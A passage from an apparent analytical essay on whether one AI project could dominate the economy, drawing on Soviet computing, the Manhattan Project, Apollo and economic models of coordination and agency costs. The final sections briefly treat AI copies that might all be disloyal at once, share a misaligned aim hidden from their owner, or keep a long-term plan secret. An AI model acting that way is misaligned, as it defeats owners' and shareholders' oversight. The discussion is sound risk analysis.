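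*How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) describes Soviet ministries as "separate fiefdoms" that did not want to share information or power, and that each set up a computer system incompatible with the others. It reports that the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion in the mid-1980s. A 200-fold increase in about fifteen years is hard to believe unless the definition of a document changed. Gerovitch's example of a factory manager who needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron is more convincing.

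The armed forces were no more cooperative. In the mid-1960s, economists asked the Ministry of Defence to let civilians use a network it was building. According to Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for and the economists were getting none, so if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

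OGAS might have failed anyway for lack of equipment. The institute responsible for developing computerised planning got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Gerovitch (2008) argues in *InterNyet* that the main obstacles were political, because Soviet nuclear and space engineers had solved harder technical problems. This is a good reason to think the network was possible, but it would not have been enough to run an economy. Planners also needed accurate figures from thousands of factories, whose managers had reasons to send flattering ones.

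| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Ryad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the time | $2.2bn | $19.4bn | 10bn roubles (estimate) |
| Workforce | about 125,000 | about 410,000 in all NASA programmes | 300,000 (Soviet sources) |
| Who had the final say | one general | NASA's programme managers | no clear authority |
| What happened to the lead | Soviet bomb in four years | the rival gave up | never had one |

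### Too much central control, or too little?

The historian Benjamin Peters disagrees that OGAS was a case of a state trying to control too much from one place. His book *How Not to Network a Nation* contrasts the Soviet failure with ARPANET, the American predecessor of the internet, which grew out of government subsidies and cooperation between researchers. In an interview with the anthropologist Ilana Gershon, he described the Soviet state as a collection of decentralised fiefdoms and said that "cooperative capitalists, not competitive socialists" built the first global networks. OGAS was also less centralised than its reputation suggests, because although Moscow would have been at the top, any two authorised users could have contacted each other directly.

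IBM's history supports Peters's view. Before System/360, IBM too sold several incompatible computer lines, and its divisions wanted to keep them. Senior managers overruled the divisions and put billions of dollars into a single compatible family. A private company thus enforced a common standard on its own units, which the Soviet state could not do even though it owned every ministry.

The Soviet ministries were powerful because the economy was centralised. A factory that disliked its ministry's computer system could not buy a better one elsewhere, and no new company could offer to connect the factories. Yet the central government did not have enough control to make the ministries cooperate. ARPANET's builders did not need approval from across the economy. They had one sponsor and a modest goal, to let research groups share computers, and Baltic Worlds suggests that this modesty may be why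 the network succeeded.

The Soviet computing case is good evidence for part of the cause premise, that an owner of nearly everything can still fail to make the parts work together. It is weaker evidence that the problem gets steadily worse with size, because the same state built nuclear weapons and put the first person into space. Its leaders gave those projects a priority they never gave OGAS.

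### Frey's argument about catching up and exploring

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues more generally, in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), that centralised bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at finding something new. When the task is clear, a central authority can set targets and punish people who miss them, but when nobody knows what will work, it has nothing to measure them against and lacks the local knowledge that Friedrich Hayek emphasised.

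Frey compares Silicon Valley, where inventors moved between start-ups that were trying many things at once, with Zelenograd, a Soviet imitation outside Moscow directed by government officials. In Japan, his other main example, close coordination between manufacturers and suppliers made car workers 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, and about two-thirds of research went into improving processes. But when software became more important than hardware, American start-ups pulled ahead, helped by antitrust cases that had opened up markets controlled by IBM and AT&T. Frey concludes that leaving AI to a few "national champions" is a mistake.

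Ryad is a problem for this theory because copying a machine that IBM had already sold was a clear case of catching up, which a centrally planned economy should have been good at. Frey could reply that Ryad had no effective centre, as the CIA found. But the same might be true of Zelenograd and OGAS, in which case they would no longer be good evidence against central control.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo also seem to contradict him, since both were centrally funded and did something that nobody had done before. His best reply would be that their goals were unusually clear. The Congressional Research Service compares both projects with federal energy research. From 1975 to 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year on energy technology in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average. Over 35 years it spent $118 billion, more than on Apollo, but people have generally judged the results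 less successful. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including a variety of fuels, commercial success and a cleaner environment. Private customers also had to want the results, while the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing.

Later results have undercut Frey's evidence from AI. He wrote that large language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 yet scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, while leaner methods had passed 20%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version. A few large companies achieved these results, partly with new training methods and while competing with one another. The scores therefore refute the idea that big developers would get stuck on this kind of problem, but they do not show that one developer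 alone would have moved as fast.

His argument is strongest as a warning that a central project may make too few independent attempts. Such a project can make several attempts itself, as Groves did with bomb fuel, but it needs enough money to duplicate work and leaders who will keep funding approaches they doubt. An AI project could run far more experiments in parallel than Groves could, but one group of people, or one model, might still choose them all.

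### How far the analogy goes

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a clear endpoint, so everyone would know when the project had succeeded, and managers could work backwards from the goal to decide what each contractor had to deliver. A company trying to produce most of world output has no such endpoint, because its customers keep changing what they want and its competitors keep improving. These cases are more relevant to a project to develop one decisive capability, such as an AI that can take over AI research.

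Groves could overrun his first estimate fifteenfold because the country was at war and Congress was not asking questions. A private company with the same overrun would probably have gone bankrupt or lost the contract. The two American successes therefore show that a project can reach its goal despite heavy coordination costs when a state will pay for them, not that the costs were low.

All three cases are far smaller than an organisation that does half the world's work. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years, and Walmart employs several times as many people as NASA's programmes did. A forecaster can learn from these cases how several hundred thousand people pursued one goal, but not what happens in an organisation so much larger.

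*Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, on the Hyperdimensional newsletter, calls nuclear weapons a poor guide to how people will use advanced AI, and questions whether AI will need data centres costing $100 billion or more. In a LessWrong discussion of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a commenter defends the comparison on narrower grounds, arguing that giant training clusters are the equivalent of uranium enrichment, the difficult step that outsiders could monitor. If that is right, a government could gain control of AI by controlling a few sites, which would not have worked with electricity or the internet.

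### Proposals for a national AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project in 2024. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 American officials would become frightened enough to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made such a project its top recommendation to Congress.

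*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and it examines who might own, fund and protect a national project. Tighter security could help a project keep its lead, but the Manhattan Project illustrates the drawback. If researchers cannot discuss their work across teams, they will repeat one another's mistakes.

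Other proposals use the Manhattan Project name for something milder. *AI-for-Science*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, calls for a national platform for AI in scientific research and describes it as a "Manhattan Project for the AI Era". The government has gone furthest in this direction with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data for AI research. The order invokes the Manhattan Project, but it does not merge the leading AI companies or take over their computers.

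A project that did so could be very large. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI how much computing it could put into training one model by the end of 2027. They assumed $244 billion a year for three years, equal to the 0.8% of GDP that NASA received at its peak. (The 0.4% given earlier is for Apollo alone.) The calculation goes as follows:

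1. About 80% of the money, or $195 billion a year, goes on hardware.
2. A dollar buys 22 billion operations per second in the first year and 30% more in each later year. Three years of spending therefore buy about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
3. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the chips could in theory perform 1.5 × 10^29 operations in that time.
4. In practice they achieve about 40% of their rated speed, but less precise arithmetic doubles that speed. The result is 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

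Berg and Ho also added up the chips that American companies would own anyway. These came to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago, and could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations. The paper's headline figure of 2 × 10^29 is between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model when they wrote. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho thought a determined government could supply it.

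Much of this comes from growth in chip production that they already expected. They estimated that merging American computing resources would alone give the largest project four or five times the computing power it would otherwise have, and bring progress in scale forward by about a year. A year could matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly, but the atomic monopoly lasted longer.

Government money would also add less than it once might have, because the largest technology companies no longer need a state to reach the scale of Apollo. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, around three times the annual budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. Not all of that spending is for AI or for American sites.

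The estimate leaves out most of what made the historical projects difficult. Berg and Ho assume ample political support and set aside the difficulty of obtaining all the chips, whose price the project might push up. They also warn that developers have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that these take time no matter how many chips are available. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected and needed much more human effort. A national project would attempt a far bigger jump in scale, with staff from several rival companies who had never worked together.

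## Estimating the cost of passing information through an organisation

Even if everyone in a merged national AI project wanted it to succeed and worked as hard as they could, they would still have to find out what their new colleagues were doing, and some would act on instructions that had changed as they were passed down. Economists have been modelling costs of this kind since the 1960s. They have measured few of the quantities in their models, but the models help show what AI would have to change before an enormous organisation could run as well as a small one.

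### Links between people, and Brooks's law

If each of *n* people has to keep in touch with all the others, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because everyone has *n* − 1 colleagues and each link joins two people. If everyone else deals only with one person at the centre, the group needs *n* − 1 links.

| Members | Links if all talk to all | Links through a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
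| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 999,999 |

Suppose that keeping in touch with one colleague takes 5% of a person's time, or two hours a week. In a group of *n* people who all keep in touch with each other, each member has 1 − 0.05(*n* − 1) of the week left for other work. The group gets most done with ten or eleven members, who together do the work of 5.5 people working undisturbed. With 21 members, nobody has any time left. If keeping in touch takes a tenth as much time, the best size rises to about 100, and those 100 people do the work of about 50. Reducing communication time therefore allows a larger group, but beyond some size, adding members still reduces the total work done.

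Fred Brooks managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he proposed Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Somebody has to divide the work again, experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep in touch with. Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying. The law is most plausible close to a deadline, when newcomers have little time to make up for the delay they cause.

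AI copies would avoid most of the training, because a developer can start a new copy with the same files and notes as an existing one. Somebody would still have to divide the work again, and each copy would have to learn what the others had done since it started.

Passing information through a hub reduces the number of links between members, but the hub's time limits how many people it can serve. If each member takes up 5% of the hub's week, it can serve twenty people. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, point out that even groups without bosses need hubs. In a large law partnership, for example, it is often hard to find out which partner to ask, so somebody takes on the job of collecting and passing on that information. A person who only passes on information can serve more people than a supervisor,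 who also has to digest it. But a big enough organisation needs several hubs, and then further hubs to connect them, which makes it a hierarchy.

### Williamson's model of control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson modelled what happens to instructions in a hierarchy. He drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had studied how stories and drawings change as people pass them along a chain. In one of Bartlett's examples, eighteen people redrew an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

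The main quantity in the model is α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Williamson thought α would be below 1 even if the two wanted the same thing. One reason is that information gets garbled as it is passed on, as with the owl. Another is that a chief executive who already works full time can learn about a new division only by learning less about the old ones.

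The model works as follows:

1. Each manager directs *s* people. A hierarchy with *n* layers, counting the chief executive and the workers at the base, has *s*^(*n*−1) workers.
2. An instruction crosses *n* − 1 gaps between layers on its way down, so a fraction α^(*n*−1) of the chief executive's intentions survives.
3. Output is proportional to the number of workers multiplied by this fraction, which is (α*s*)^(*n*−1).

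With *s* = 7 and seven layers, the base has 7^6 = 117,649 workers. They keep 0.9^6, or 53%, of their effectiveness if α is 0.9, and 94% if α is 0.99.

Losing effectiveness does not limit size by itself, because output still grows with each layer as long as α*s* is above 1. The limit comes from wages. Williamson assumed that pay rises by a constant ratio from one level to the next, which makes the cost of management per base worker almost the same however many layers there are. Let *c* be the cost of one base worker plus his share of the managers, and *v* the value of what he would produce if he were fully effective, after paying for materials. Then

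profit = *s*^(*n*−1) × (*v*α^(*n*−1) − *c*).

The number of workers grows with each layer while the profit on each one falls, and eventually the profit on each becomes a loss. Suppose *v* is 2 and *c* is 1, with α at 0.9:

| Layers | Workers at the base | Effectiveness | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16,807 | 59% | 3,042 |
| 7 | 117,649 | 53% | 7,398 |
| 8 | 823,543 | 48% | −35,747 |

The best number of layers is seven, and it rises to 69 if α rises to 0.99. But a hierarchy with only thirteen layers would have 13.8 billion workers at its base, more than the population of the Earth, and they would keep 89% of their effectiveness. There is a limit for any α below 1, but at 0.99 it is far beyond the size of the world economy.

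Losses build up slowly because a hierarchy needs only one more layer each time it grows sevenfold. Doubling the workforce reduces effectiveness by about 4% at α = 0.9 and by about 0.4% at α = 0.99. Anyone who relies on Williamson's mechanism to rule out a dominant AI project therefore has to argue that α would stay well below 0.99.

Competition makes the limit tighter. At α = 0.99, a rival with three layers keeps 98% of its effectiveness, so the thirteen-layer organisation is about 10% less productive per worker and would need economies of scale worth at least that much to compete. At α = 0.9, the rival keeps 81% and the thirteen-layer organisation keeps 28%, a gap that very few economies of scale could make up for.

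Nobody knows what α is in a typical firm, and it may not be a single number. *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling people. Control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency between levels. This suggests a project would lose less if it could define its goals as results somebody can check, such as a test score. Such goals are harder to define for research, and the study covered only three levels, far fewer than thirteen.

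### Disputes about whether losses build up

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, attribute control loss to shirking instead of garbling. In their model, a supervisor checks on subordinates, who lose pay if he catches them idle. If they cannot tell when he is watching, a high enough wage keeps them working all the time, and the same threat of lost pay keeps the supervisors working. Effort then does not decline from one layer to the next. Calvo and Wellisz conclude that in this case the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size, but that a limit may return if workers know when someone is watching.

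Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Calvo and Wellisz's result, and cite a later paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Even if the result is right, it only deals with effort, which is a matter of agency costs. A subordinate who works hard can still misunderstand what his boss wants.

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller raised a more relevant objection in 1980, arguing that monitoring could correct errors before they accumulated. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. Their reply somewhat misses the point, because monitoring only has to repair a damaged copy. An experienced foreman can often recognise an absurd order and ask about it. Computers routinely send extra digits with a message so that the receiver can detect and fix errors.

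Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, a much stronger claim than Williamson's. They simulated a boss and a worker, both honest, over 100 rounds of orders and reports. A boss who slightly misunderstands the work asks for information that isn't quite what she needs, and the answers make her misunderstanding worse. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, and it collapsed in the other two when the simulation ran longer.

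This result depends heavily on one assumption. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and control never collapsed. It collapsed only after one term was raised to the power 1.2, which made distortion grow faster as information got worse. The psychological experiments cited for this change support it in general, but not the specific value of 1.2.

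### Delay

Managers also need time to process information, even if they never garble it. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) represented managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it needed and how long it took to act on information after receiving it.

Suppose a company wants to know which of its eight branches sold the most. A single manager who compares two figures at a time needs seven steps. Four managers can compare four pairs at once, two of them can then compare the winners, and one can make the last comparison, so the answer arrives in three steps. With a million branches, sharing the work this way cuts the delay from 999,999 steps to 20. Each doubling in the number of branches adds only one step, but adding more managers cannot reduce the delay below 20 steps. Radner's model also counts the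 time each message takes, so sharing the work saves less time than this example suggests and uses more of the managers' time in total.

Delay matters because information goes out of date. In *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, Van Zandt (1994) describes a head office that divides resources among shops whose needs keep changing. If each addition or multiplication takes one period, the head office needs 4 + log₂*n* periods to work out the allocation for *n* shops. With 1,024 shops, it acts on figures that are 14 periods old.

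The company could instead group the shops into 32 divisions of 32. Each division office needs 9 periods to divide resources among its own shops, but the head office has to wait for the divisions' totals, so it acts on figures 18 periods old. If information loses a tenth of its predictive value each period, the divisions' information keeps 39% of its value and the head office's keeps 15%, compared with 23% under the single office.

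When managers cost money, Van Zandt finds that a firm has an optimal size, which is smaller when conditions change faster. When managers cost nothing, he finds no limit on the firm's size, although the head office's decisions become less valuable as the firm grows. If AI made management nearly free, an organisation could therefore become enormous while its head office contributed very little. One owner would still control all of it, but it might not produce much more than its divisions would as separate firms.

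Van Zandt and Radner's *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1999) shows that delay does not always make large firms perform worse than small ones. A large firm can copy a small one by using fresh data about some of its markets and older data about the rest. It also gains when information about one market helps it forecast another. Delay is more likely to outweigh these advantages when the firm needs recent data specific to each market.

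### Specialists and hard problems

Organisations accept these costs partly because specialists work faster. *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) weighs this gain against the time people need to absorb information from others. Suppose a case has a legal part and a financial part. A generalist takes 10 minutes over each, or 20 in all, while two specialists take 7 minutes each, or 14 in all. Dividing the case saves time only if the second specialist can absorb the first one's notes in less than 6 minutes.

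If AI made all of this work ten times as fast, the comparison would have the same result. A model that already knew both law and finance would change the comparison more, because dividing the case would have little benefit, and a model handling the whole case would need no notes. General models may therefore reduce coordination costs mainly by making some communication unnecessary.

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains hierarchy as a way of sorting problems by difficulty. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the others up to people who know about rarer ones. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) shows how a manager's time limits the number of workers they can support. If each worker meets one problem a day and fails to solve a fraction *q* of them, and each question takes a fraction *h* of the manager's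 day, the manager can support 1/(*hq*) workers.

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each question takes a tenth of a manager's day, one manager can support 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. If workers solve 95%, the manager can support 200. Halving the time per question while workers still solve 80% raises the number only to 100. Better workers can therefore let a manager support more people even if communication gets no faster.

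Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that this kind of hierarchy raises the output of American lawyers by at least 30%. It need not have a diseconomy of scale. In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's version, costs rise only in proportion to output if the firm can add as many people at the top as it needs. An AI project could do the equivalent by running more copies of its best model, whereas a human firm has trouble duplicating its best problem-solver.

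### What AI might change

| Quantity | Possible change with AI | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | under a minute for a book that takes a person about seven hours | measured |
| Amount read at once | about a million tokens (word fragments), or several books | measured as a capacity, but models do not use all of it equally well |
| Fraction of intent surviving each layer, α | closer to 1 | conjecture for large organisations |
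| Span of control, *s* | hundreds or thousands | conjecture |
| Delay | shorter steps | measured for single tasks, conjecture for large organisations |

Long context could remove layers of management by letting each manager read more reports. If every copy writes a 500-token report, a copy that can read a million tokens can take in 2,000 reports, so two levels of readers are enough for 4 million copies. At α = 0.9, such an organisation keeps 81% of its effectiveness, whereas one with a span of seven would need eight levels of readers and keep 43%.

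However, the 4 million reports contain 2 billion tokens, and the copy at the top reads only 1 million of those tokens. Removing layers reduces how many times a message is retold, but most of the detail still has to be left out. The top copy could search the original reports, which a human chief executive rarely has time to do, but it would have to know what to look for.

Wider spans may also lower α, because each subordinate gets less attention. Raising the span from 7 to 49 cuts the gaps above 117,649 workers from six to three. This raises effectiveness from 53% to 73% if α stays at 0.9, but the gain disappears if α falls to 0.81.

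Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to let a headquarters process more information, and so to move more decisions to the centre. They cite growing concentration in retail, finance and utilities as early evidence. But retail was becoming more concentrated long before today's AI, so this does little to show how much more information a headquarters can now process.

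Copies of one model might also exchange their internal representations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, instead of writing messages. Researchers have tried this with small groups of models, but those experiments don't measure α across many layers of an organisation. Because the copies have the same training, they may understand one another well, but they may also all misread an instruction in the same way, which would make them poor at catching one another's mistakes.

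Faster AI shortens delay, but the benefit depends on how fast conditions change. In Van Zandt's example, a single office that worked ten times as fast would act on data 1.4 periods old instead of 14, and the data would keep 86% of their predictive value instead of 23%. If rivals also used fast AI and conditions changed ten times as fast, the data would again keep only 23%. Van Zandt and Radner suggest a similar explanation for why better information technology has not simply led to larger firms. A project would gain most from fast AI while its rivals lacked it.

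## Estimating the cost of conflicting interests, and what AI copies would remove

Employees may want their organisation to succeed, but they also want promotions, bigger budgets and easier work. Economists call the losses from pursuing these at the organisation's expense agency costs. Most models of information loss leave them out because they assume that everyone wants the organisation to succeed. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided agency costs into what the principal (such as an owner) spends monitoring the agent (such as a manager), what the agent spends reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains. Suppose a shop manager would waste $100,000 a year if left alone. The owner pays an inspector $20,000, the manager pays $5,000 for an independent audit, and together these cut the waste to $15,000. The agency cost is $40,000.

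Agency costs limit the size of firms only if they eventually become worse inside a growing firm than they would be between separate firms. Separate firms have them too, since a company that buys from an outside supplier has to worry that the supplier will cut corners. Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, quote the economist Oliver Hart, who observed that agency theory is consistent with one huge firm that ties its divisions together with good incentive contracts, and also with many small firms that have contracts with one another.

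McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, modelled one way that conflicting interests can limit a firm's size. A manager knows more than the owner about what the firm can do, and he can profit from this, for instance by claiming that an easy target is hard. The owner can recover some of the money only by paying the manager less than the full value of his extra output, which gives him less reason to produce it. The loss grows with each layer of managers. But the result depends on what contracts the firm can write. Canbäck and colleagues cite a later model in which long hierarchies avoid this loss under fairly restrictive conditions.

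### Why a merged firm cannot simply leave its parts alone

Oliver Williamson, who also modelled the loss of control in hierarchies, posed a puzzle about mergers. Suppose two companies merge, and the new head office lets each carry on as before and steps in only when this would help, a policy Williamson called selective intervention. The merged company should do at least as well as the two did separately, and better whenever coordination helps. The same reasoning applies to every further merger, so one firm should end up owning everything. Anyone who thinks internal costs limit the size of firms has to explain why selective intervention fails.

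His own explanation, as Milgrom and Roberts (1990) summarise it, is that the person who runs the acquired company loses her reason to run it well. When she owned it, she kept the profits. After the acquisition, head office might promise her a share, but it also controls the internal prices and accounting rules that determine the profits. Head office also can't easily see whether she is looking after the machinery, and she may resign before any neglect shows.

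Milgrom and Roberts think this argument has considerable merit but relies too heavily on physical assets, since law firms and software companies have few and still don't grow without limit. They put more weight on authority itself, because a boss with the power to make helpful interventions can also make unhelpful ones. Some bosses meddle because they think that is a manager's job, and others because they want to promote a protégé. Even an honest and sensible boss has a problem, because subordinates who know she might intervene put effort into persuading her.

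Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. Employees waste time on lobbying, and they distort what they report, so head office makes worse decisions. Head office may also adopt rules that would be foolish if nobody lobbied, such as promoting people by seniority or keeping staff away from the executives who decide their pay. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, similarly argues that rigid rules can be the best available response to lobbying, and that lobbying can affect the boundaries between firms.

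It is hard for the boss to ignore lobbying, because the staff know she will later want to do what is best for the company. Suppose she promises to promote whoever produces the most. When the time comes, someone else is better qualified for the new job, and promoting him would be better for the company. The staff can see this coming, so they neglect their current work to improve their qualifications. The boss would do better if she could bind herself in advance, but then she would also have to give up some interventions that would help.

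In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Houston had been paying key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives thought they could save money on pay, or that employees in other divisions envied Houston's bonuses. An independent Houston would have faced neither problem. Acquisitions fail for many other reasons, so this case is better evidence that influence costs exist than that they are typically large.

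### Evidence on size and incentives

The incentive problem is clearest when a manager can observe only a team's total output. If five engineers share a bonus equally, each gets a fifth of whatever their extra work adds to it. In a team of 500, each gets a five-hundredth, so they have little reason to do extra work. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) argued that small teams can therefore write better contracts for encouraging effort and attracting talented people.

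Zenger (1994), in *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, predicted that small firms would tie pay more closely to performance, and therefore attract more capable engineers and get more effort out of them. Data from 912 current and former engineering employees of two large high-technology companies generally supported these predictions. The findings are relevant to AI developers because research is a large part of their work. But engineers who leave a large company may differ from those who stay in ways that have little to do with contracts, and the study covered only two companies.

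Canbäck and colleagues looked for the same kind of cost in 1998 data on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million. They chose a measurable proxy for each of four internal costs from Williamson's work. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, so −0.5 means that firms one standard deviation higher on a measure were half a standard deviation lower on the outcome, after allowing for the other measures. Asterisks mark links with performance that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The link with size is the product of two of their coefficients.

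| Internal cost | What stood for it | Link with size | Link with growth | Link with profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low commitment | labour cost per unit | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Insulated managers | age of the company, tenure of its officers | 0.54 | −0.61* | −0.46 |
| Weak incentives | research spending as a share of sales | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Distorted communication | number of management levels | 0.87 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

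These results are weaker evidence for diseconomies of scale than Canbäck and colleagues take them to be. The measure most closely tied to size, the number of management levels, has no clear link with performance. Weak incentives are linked to lower profits, but only slightly to size. Multiplying the two links implies that an increase in size of one standard deviation lowers profitability by only 0.07 standard deviations through weaker incentives. Research spending is also an odd measure of weak incentives, because it reduces the current year's profit regardless of its effect on motivation.

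The case is stronger for insulated managers, where the same multiplication gives a 0.33 standard deviation fall in growth. But old companies with long-serving officers may grow slowly because their markets have stopped growing. Canbäck and colleagues also found that economies of scale raised profitability. They concluded that the costs and benefits of size roughly cancel in large firms, which would explain why size and performance are only weakly correlated overall.

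As a rough upper estimate of the possible savings, Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* attributes up to 25% of a large manufacturer's cost of goods sold to organisational slack, which includes communication problems as well as conflicting interests. If AI eliminated all of it, the manufacturer could make a third more goods for the same money (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). That gain would be large, but it would happen only once, and a rival with the same AI would get it too. In the terms of Coase's furniture maker, it would mostly lower *a*, the cost of arranging the first job, whereas the case for a dominant AI project depends on *b*, how fast costs rise with each further job. None of these studies gives a good estimate of *b*.

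### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai (2019) made the case that AI would change *b* in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Many industries have large economies of scale. They come from fixed costs, from networks that become more useful as they grow, and from mergers between monopolies.
2. Coordination costs among humans grow faster than the number of people, so companies stop growing at some size.
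3. Many of these costs exist because people value different things. They hide information, check up on one another, and spend money on proving that they can be trusted.
4. AI workers that were all intent-aligned to the chief executive, meaning that they tried to do what he wanted, would have no such costs.
5. Companies of this kind could therefore grow much larger. For efficiency alone, copies of one AI might as well control the whole economy.
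6. Some governments would foresee this, nationalise production and put it under one AI that answered to a leader or a small group. Countries that refused would fall behind, unless they had some other advantage.

An example with two monopolists shows the value of honest reporting. Suppose one makes engines for $2 each, and the other puts them in toy boats at no further cost. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 10 − *P* boats. As separate companies, the engine maker does best by charging $6, and the boat builder then charges $8 and sells two boats. Their combined profit is $12. If they merge and the engine division charges only its $2 cost, the best price for a boat is $6. The merged company sells four boats and makes a profit of $16, so customers and owners both gain.

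A human who runs the engine division might get a bonus based on its profit. If he convinces head office that an engine costs $4, the company sells three boats and makes $15. An AI copy with no stake in the division would report the true cost, and the company would make a dollar more.

Workers like this would also remove much of the obstacle to selective intervention. Dai, following an idea of Robin Hanson's, described a company whose divisions operate like separate firms while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. In a human company, the possibility of her intervening would lead to the lobbying that Milgrom and Roberts describe. Copies that wanted only what she wanted would have no reason to lobby, and they wouldn't resign over their bonuses as Houston's staff presumably did.

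AI copies would not solve the problem of a bad boss, though. An intent-aligned AI might advise against a foolish intervention, but if the boss insisted, it would carry out the order promptly and well. Human subordinates sometimes protect a company by delaying such orders.

The weakest step is the claim that human coordination costs grow faster than headcount, for which Dai gives no figures. He refers to discussions of *Moral Mazes*, sociologist Robert Jackall's account of politics among American corporate managers. The book describes some awful behaviour but doesn't establish how the cost of that behaviour varies with company size. If agency costs are large but roughly proportional to headcount, removing them makes every company more productive without giving the biggest one any special advantage.

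### Loyal parts and copied managers

Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the parts of an AI system, unlike human workers, need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so the system could avoid much of the inefficiency that agency problems cause in human enterprises. Perfectly loyal parts would also help it keep a long-term plan secret. But Bostrom expected the usual problems to limit an AI project for as long as humans operated it.

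In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines such a company. His example is Google, where Sundar Pichai cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI version of Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would review every change to the software and handle every negotiation. A central version would learn from what all the copies had seen, and Patel thinks running it could justify spending $100 billion a year on computing. He sees no principal-agent problem among the copies, because they would all work only for the company's profits. He gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

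He also identifies an agency problem that would get worse. The AI managers would know everything about the company, while its shareholders would still know what he describes as roughly nothing. Shareholders today at least benefit from disagreements among managers, some of whom complain, leak or resign when they see something wrong, but a company with one mind in every job would have no such people.

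Replacing human managers with copies of one AI changes the risk as well as the average cost. Suppose each of 10,000 human managers has an independent 1% chance of being seriously disloyal. The company will have about 100 disloyal managers, and it can budget for that as shops do for theft. Now suppose the managers are 10,000 copies of one AI, with a 99% chance that none are disloyal and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number of disloyal managers is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

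A forecaster should not conclude from Dai's argument that the project's owner would benefit from low internal coordination costs. Those costs can be low only if the copies share an aim with one another, but the owner need not share it. If alignment failed in the same way in every copy, the project might still coordinate extremely well, but the owner would not benefit.

### Which costs would remain

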